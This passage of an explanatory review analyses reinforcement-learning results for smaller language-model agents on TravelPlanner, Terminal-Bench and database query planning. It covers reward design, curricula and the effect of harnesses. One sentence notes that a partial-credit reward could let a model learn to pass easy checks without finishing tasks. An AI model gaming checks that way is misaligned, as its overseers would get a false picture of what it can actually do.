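| SFT, then GRPO with staged reward | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Size made a large difference under every reward. The models come from one family (Qwen2.5) and had the same training requests, rewards and reinforcement learning settings, so these can't explain the gap. However, the smallest model had six passes through the demonstrations and the others had four, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The models also began reinforcement learning with different success rates, and the larger ones gained more from it. Under the dense reward, the gains over SFT were 26, 35 and 43 percentage points, from the smallest model to the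 largest.

The comparison doesn't control for what a larger model knows, how accurately it adds up prices or how well it reads long search results. Under the dense reward, the share of itineraries that passed every common-sense check rose from 71.6% with the smallest model to 87.4% with the largest. The share that met all the user's requirements roughly doubled, from 33.4% to 66.5%. This larger gain may partly reflect better planning, because keeping to a budget means trading a better hotel against cheaper meals, while avoiding a repeated restaurant is more a matter of memory. But keeping to a budget also takes correct arithmetic, and some requirements, such as a smoking room, only need a careful search.

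TravelPlanner is a lenient test of planning. Its tools only look up information, so the agent can't do anything irreversible before it submits the itinerary. It can make up to 60 tool calls, while the successful demonstrations averaged about nine.

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, that the 7-billion-parameter model does best with the dense reward, and that rewarding only complete success isn't enough. The evidence for the last claim is weak, because rewarding only success came within about three points of the best reward at every size, and with 1,000 test requests, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about two points. The dense reward's six-point lead over the staged one at 7 billion parameters is more convincing. However, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 41.9% after SFT to 36.7% after training with the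 dense reward, while it rose slightly, to 42.9%, with the bonuses-only reward.

Task-specific training mattered more than size in one comparison. Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, solved 11.8% of the test requests without task-specific training, about a third of the share the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved after training.

### Why learning stalls when success is rare

Without the demonstrations, none of these small models could have learned much from a reward for complete success alone, because GRPO would then need at least one success in a group. By the pass@k formula, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing a success at a success rate of 10%, about 8% at 1%, and 0.8% at 0.1%.

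Each of Wu and colleagues' updates used 32 requests, with eight attempts at each. At a 10% success rate, about 18 of the 32 requests would have at least one successful attempt. At a 0.1% success rate, 77% of updates would contain no successes. Success rates easily fall this low on long tasks, since a model that gets each of ten necessary decisions right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts.

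**Curricula** start with easier tasks. If the same model first practises on tasks with three such decisions, it succeeds 12.5% of the time, and 66% of groups contain a success. If this practice raises its accuracy to 80% per decision, it then completes the ten-decision task in about 11% of attempts, often enough for GRPO to train on it directly.

Wu and colleagues' results fit this account. Their 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% when trained on hard ones alone. Surprisingly, training only on hard requests slightly reduced how well it met the user's requirements (47.2%, against 51.0% with the mixture). Most of the loss was in common sense, where the share of itineraries that passed every check fell from 83.0% to 48.4%, apparently because a model that rarely gets a whole itinerary right has trouble learning even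 the simple parts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's starting success rate from 0% to 6.9%. If all requests are equally hard, a group of eight attempts then has a 44% chance of containing at least one success, which explains how rewarding only complete success could work so well afterwards.

Yang and colleagues give partial rewards, scoring each attempt by the number of automatic checks it passes, divided by 20. A failed attempt that passes seven checks gets 0.35, while one that passes two gets 0.10, so training can favour the better of the two. However, a model could learn to pass easy checks without finishing any task. In earlier runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, this reward encouraged increasingly long attempts.

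Yang and colleagues' run with an all-or-nothing reward never reached the score of their SFT model. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because that run also began from the untrained model, used different tasks and lacked other improvements.

**Distillation** from a stronger model works even if every attempt fails, as in the crafting world.

All four methods let a model learn from tasks it almost never completes, without adding parameters. A flat learning curve under an outcome reward therefore doesn't show that a model is too small for a task.

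### T1 at the command line

T1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. The active parameters largely determine how much compute it takes to run, but all 122 billion can store knowledge, so T1 isn't a small model.

Yang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and trained it with PPO on 15,000 synthetic command-line tasks that don't overlap with the test tasks. During testing, a program called Terminus-2 (the harness) passed the model's commands to a real computer and returned the output. The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 automatically checked tasks. Terminal-Bench Hard has 100 separate tasks.

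| Test | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Its easy tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Its medium tasks | 56% | 58% | 78% |
| Its hard tasks | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |

The 64.0% is probably slightly inflated, because it is the best score among the checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested on the same benchmark. Even so, an improvement of nearly 15 points from reinforcement learning is large.

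Almost none of that improvement came from the benchmark's hard tasks. This could reflect a limit on planning, or it could be a result of the training method. To save time, the researchers started 560 attempts for each update, kept the first 512 to finish, and cancelled the rest, which were disproportionately attempts at the hardest kinds of task. Training also raised the score on Terminal-Bench Hard by nearly 10 points, so it did help with some difficult tasks.

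Much of the improvement may come from persistence. T1 averaged 94 turns per task in testing, compared with 32 for the SFT model. Zhu and colleagues' experiments showed that a trained model can gain from extra turns without making better first choices, and Yang and colleagues don't compare T1 with the SFT model under a tight turn budget. On six tasks that T1 failed, it used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40. Poor planning may explain this difference, but T1 also had written reasoning switched off, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, and could read only about half as much text at once.

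Current frontier models do much better. T1 came within about two points of Claude Opus 4.7 in Yang and colleagues' comparison. But Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a leaderboard that uses the same harness, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% on 1 October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. These testers may allow more time or reasoning, and the test setup can change scores a lot. GPT-5.4 scored 54.8% with Terminus-2 and 77.3% with OpenAI's own Codex CLI.

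Terminal-Bench 2.1 is no longer hard for the best models. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that every task in the benchmark has now been solved by at least one model. On its successor, Terminal-Bench 3.0, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.4% of 74 tasks, and the open-weight GLM 5.2 solved 5.1%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 workflows from scientists' own research, Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0%, and the best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, solved 8.1%.

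Even the strongest models fall short of professionals on some everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

### Agents-A1 and the value of demonstrations

Agents-A1, from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes the model's three stages of training. The team first fine-tuned it on about 100,000 long demonstrations. They then trained specialist teacher models for different kinds of work, some with reinforcement learning. In the third stage, they distilled the teachers into one model.

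| Test | Base model | After demonstrations | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Research (research-level science) | 2.5% | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning competitions) | 24.2% | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37.1% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 47.4% | 41.6% | 47.6% |

Most of the improvement on the first three tests came from demonstrations. The science teacher model, trained without reinforcement learning, scored 54.3% on FrontierScience-Research, well above the final model. On MLE-Bench-Lite, the final model won a medal in 29 of 66 runs, only three more than after the first stage. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, hardly changed. These results are good evidence that a mid-sized model can learn professional tasks, but we can learn little from them about what reinforcement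 learning contributes.

The harness again makes a large difference. On MLE-Bench-Lite, Agents-A1 could write code, run it, keep notes, return to earlier solutions and hand analysis to a helper, and it had 12 hours for each competition. On τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the base model's official score was 81.2%, but the Agents-A1 team measured only about 33% in its own test. The team's final model scored 79.8%, which is 1.4 points below the base model's official score but about 47 points above the team's own measurement.

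In the team's comparisons, Agents-A1 beats trillion-parameter models such as Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several tests, including an olympiad-level science test where it scored 79.0%. But it used tools on that test, while the models it beat did not. Those models also aren't the current frontier, since Moonshot has replaced Kimi-K2.6 with Kimi K3.

### A small model that chooses database plans

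The clearest result for a small model on a professional task is in databases. When a query combines several tables, the order in which the database joins them can greatly affect how long the query takes, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of tables. The database Postgres picks an order by estimating how many rows each step will produce.

Bansal (2026), in *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose query plans for Postgres. The model first learned to imitate about 500 attempts by GPT-6 Astra. It then trained with a variant of GRPO, sending each plan to Postgres, which ran the query and timed it against the default plan. In Bansal's illustration, the default takes 118 milliseconds, a plan that takes 74 earns a reward of +0.47, and one that takes 163 earns −0.32. These rewards match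 the natural logarithm of the default time divided by the new time. Slightly bad plans score higher than terrible ones, so the model can learn from a group of plans even if none beats the default.

The trained model cut the running time of 113 queries by 44.7% (an 81% speedup). At first, it failed to produce any plan for 99 of them, so some of the improvement must come from learning the output format. Much of the rest may come from GPT-6 Astra's example.

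"Plan" is a database term here, and a model could choose a good one without planning. It could predict the size of each intermediate result and compare several join orders, or it could learn rules of thumb such as joining the most heavily filtered table first. Testing the model on a database with the same tables but very different contents would help distinguish these two methods, because the best join orders would change while the queries looked the same.

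### Fixed ceiling or moving limit?

These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed performance limit for each model size. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the same 3-billion-parameter model solved 0%, 12.2%, 25.9% or 49.9% of requests, depending on how it was trained. They also tested ARPO, an algorithm that explores more where the model's output is more uncertain. With the bonuses-only reward, replacing GRPO with ARPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 30.1% to 37.5% but did not help the larger models.

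Model size still matters a great deal even when the training is good. No version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the 3-billion-parameter one trained on the full mixture of requests, and no version of the 3-billion-parameter model matched the 7-billion-parameter one. Wu and colleagues go too far in calling this a fundamental limit of the smaller models' capacity, because every model had the same modest amount of reinforcement learning, about 155 updates in the standard setting. To find a ceiling, they would have to keep training the small model with better demonstrations and easier starting tasks until nothing improved its results.

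Even a real ceiling on TravelPlanner scores might not reflect a limit on planning ability. A simple check would be to give all three models the same search results and a calculator that keeps the running total. If the smallest model then matched the largest, its weakness was in searching and arithmetic. If it still chose hotels that left too little money for the rest of the trip, weak planning would be a much better explanation.
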